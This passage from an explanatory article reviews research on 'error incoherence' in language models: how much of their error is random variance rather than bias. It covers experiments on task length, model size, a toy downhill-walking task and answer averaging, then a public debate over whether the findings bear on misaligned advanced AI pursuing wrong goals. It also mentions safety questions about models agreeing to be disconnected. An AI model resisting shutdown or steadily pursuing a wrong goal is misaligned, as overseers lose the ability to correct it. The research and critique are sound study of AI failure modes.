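The tests used models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired software (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions, such as whether they would agree to be disconnected. For multiple choice, the researchers mainly used a version of the split based on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

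On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain much of this, since models think longer about hard questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but about the same average accuracy.

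That doesn't prove that length causes the variation. A run may be long because the model made a mistake early and spent a long time trying to recover from it. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

METR's figures allow a rough comparison between its long tasks and the simulated workday. If GPT-5 always failed a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always passed a third and varied on the rest, then at most about a fifth of its error came from variation. The estimated share for GPT-6.2 Astra in the simulated workday is between 29% and 41%. In both cases, most failures were on tasks that the model failed repeatedly. But pass-or-fail scores don't record whether a model failed the same task in six different ways, so these estimates would miss some of what Hägele and colleagues meant by variation.

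The effect of model size was less clear. The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were less random. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, while variance shrank more slowly on the hard questions.

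### A model trained to walk downhill

To study size under tighter control, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of their own on an artificial task. Imagine a valley that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, described by the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top} A\,(x-b)$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and $A$ sets the shape of the slopes. A simple hand-written program walks towards the bottom in steps of fixed length, always in the steepest direction. The models saw many of these walks, written out as digits, and learned to predict the next step from the current position. The researchers then let them walk by themselves from new starting points, each step beginning wherever the model's previous step had ended.

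Error-incoherence rose with every step in models of all sizes. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. Error-incoherence plateaued at a lower level in small models because at some point they could no longer follow the right path, and a model that always gets stuck in the same way has little variance.

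This result clearly shows that bias and variance can shrink at different rates. It is weaker evidence about chatbots and agents because the models only imitated one simple program and did no reasoning that could have helped them detect a bad step.

### Averaging several answers

Asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers reduces random error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. For the successor model in the example above, averaging six answers would cut variance from 6 to 1 and leave bias at 4. Error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 20%, and total error from 10 to 5.

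Combining answers works for a multiple-choice question, but a novel in which Nora is 45 can't be averaged with one in which she is 39, and an agent can't take back five of the six emails it has sent. Even where combining answers is possible, it may help less than using a better model. Sinha and colleagues considered whether larger models last longer at the running-sum task because they contain redundant circuits whose errors cancel out. They tried to imitate this by combining parallel answers from a model, but doing so didn't reproduce the gains from increasing model size.

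### The argument over "incoherence"

The first version of the paper used the word "incoherence" without qualification, and Anthropic's researchers presented the results as evidence about how very advanced AI would fail. They argued that if errors become more random as models become more capable, future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

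*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". By the paper's definition, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would be almost entirely incoherent, yet it would hardly ever fail at its task. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. The post also disputes the claim about size, arguing that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. In the artificial valley, the small models missed the bottom because they lacked skill, so their bias has little to do with pursuing the wrong goal.

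Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologized for the accompanying blog post, which he called hasty and in parts sloppy, but defended the paper. He pointed out that capability and error-incoherence rose together in two of its three comparisons. Those were the artificial valley and a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of various animals, organizations, humans and AI models by impression. Only the third comparison tested real language models of different sizes, and its results were mixed, so the critic has the stronger argument on this point.

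Sohl-Dickstein's other reply is more persuasive. Critics had asked how models could be getting less coherent while companies work so hard to make them succeed at long tasks. He answered that companies try to reduce total error but put no real effort into controlling how much of the remaining error is bias and how much is variance. A model can finish longer tasks while a growing share of its remaining failures is random, so METR's rising horizons don't contradict the paper. The critic also accepts that the paper could fairly have reported that errors become more random as tasks get longer, and both sides consider this the strongest finding.

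Hägele and colleagues have since revised their text. They now use the term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They still conclude that increasing model size alone is unlikely to remove this incoherence, partly because people will give stronger models longer tasks.

Another reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the original word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. It listed two other possible meanings of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related, as they were in the running-sum experiment. The same recordings could be used to study the second, since 30 runs of a long task also provide 30 transcripts in which to look for the first mistake and see what followed.
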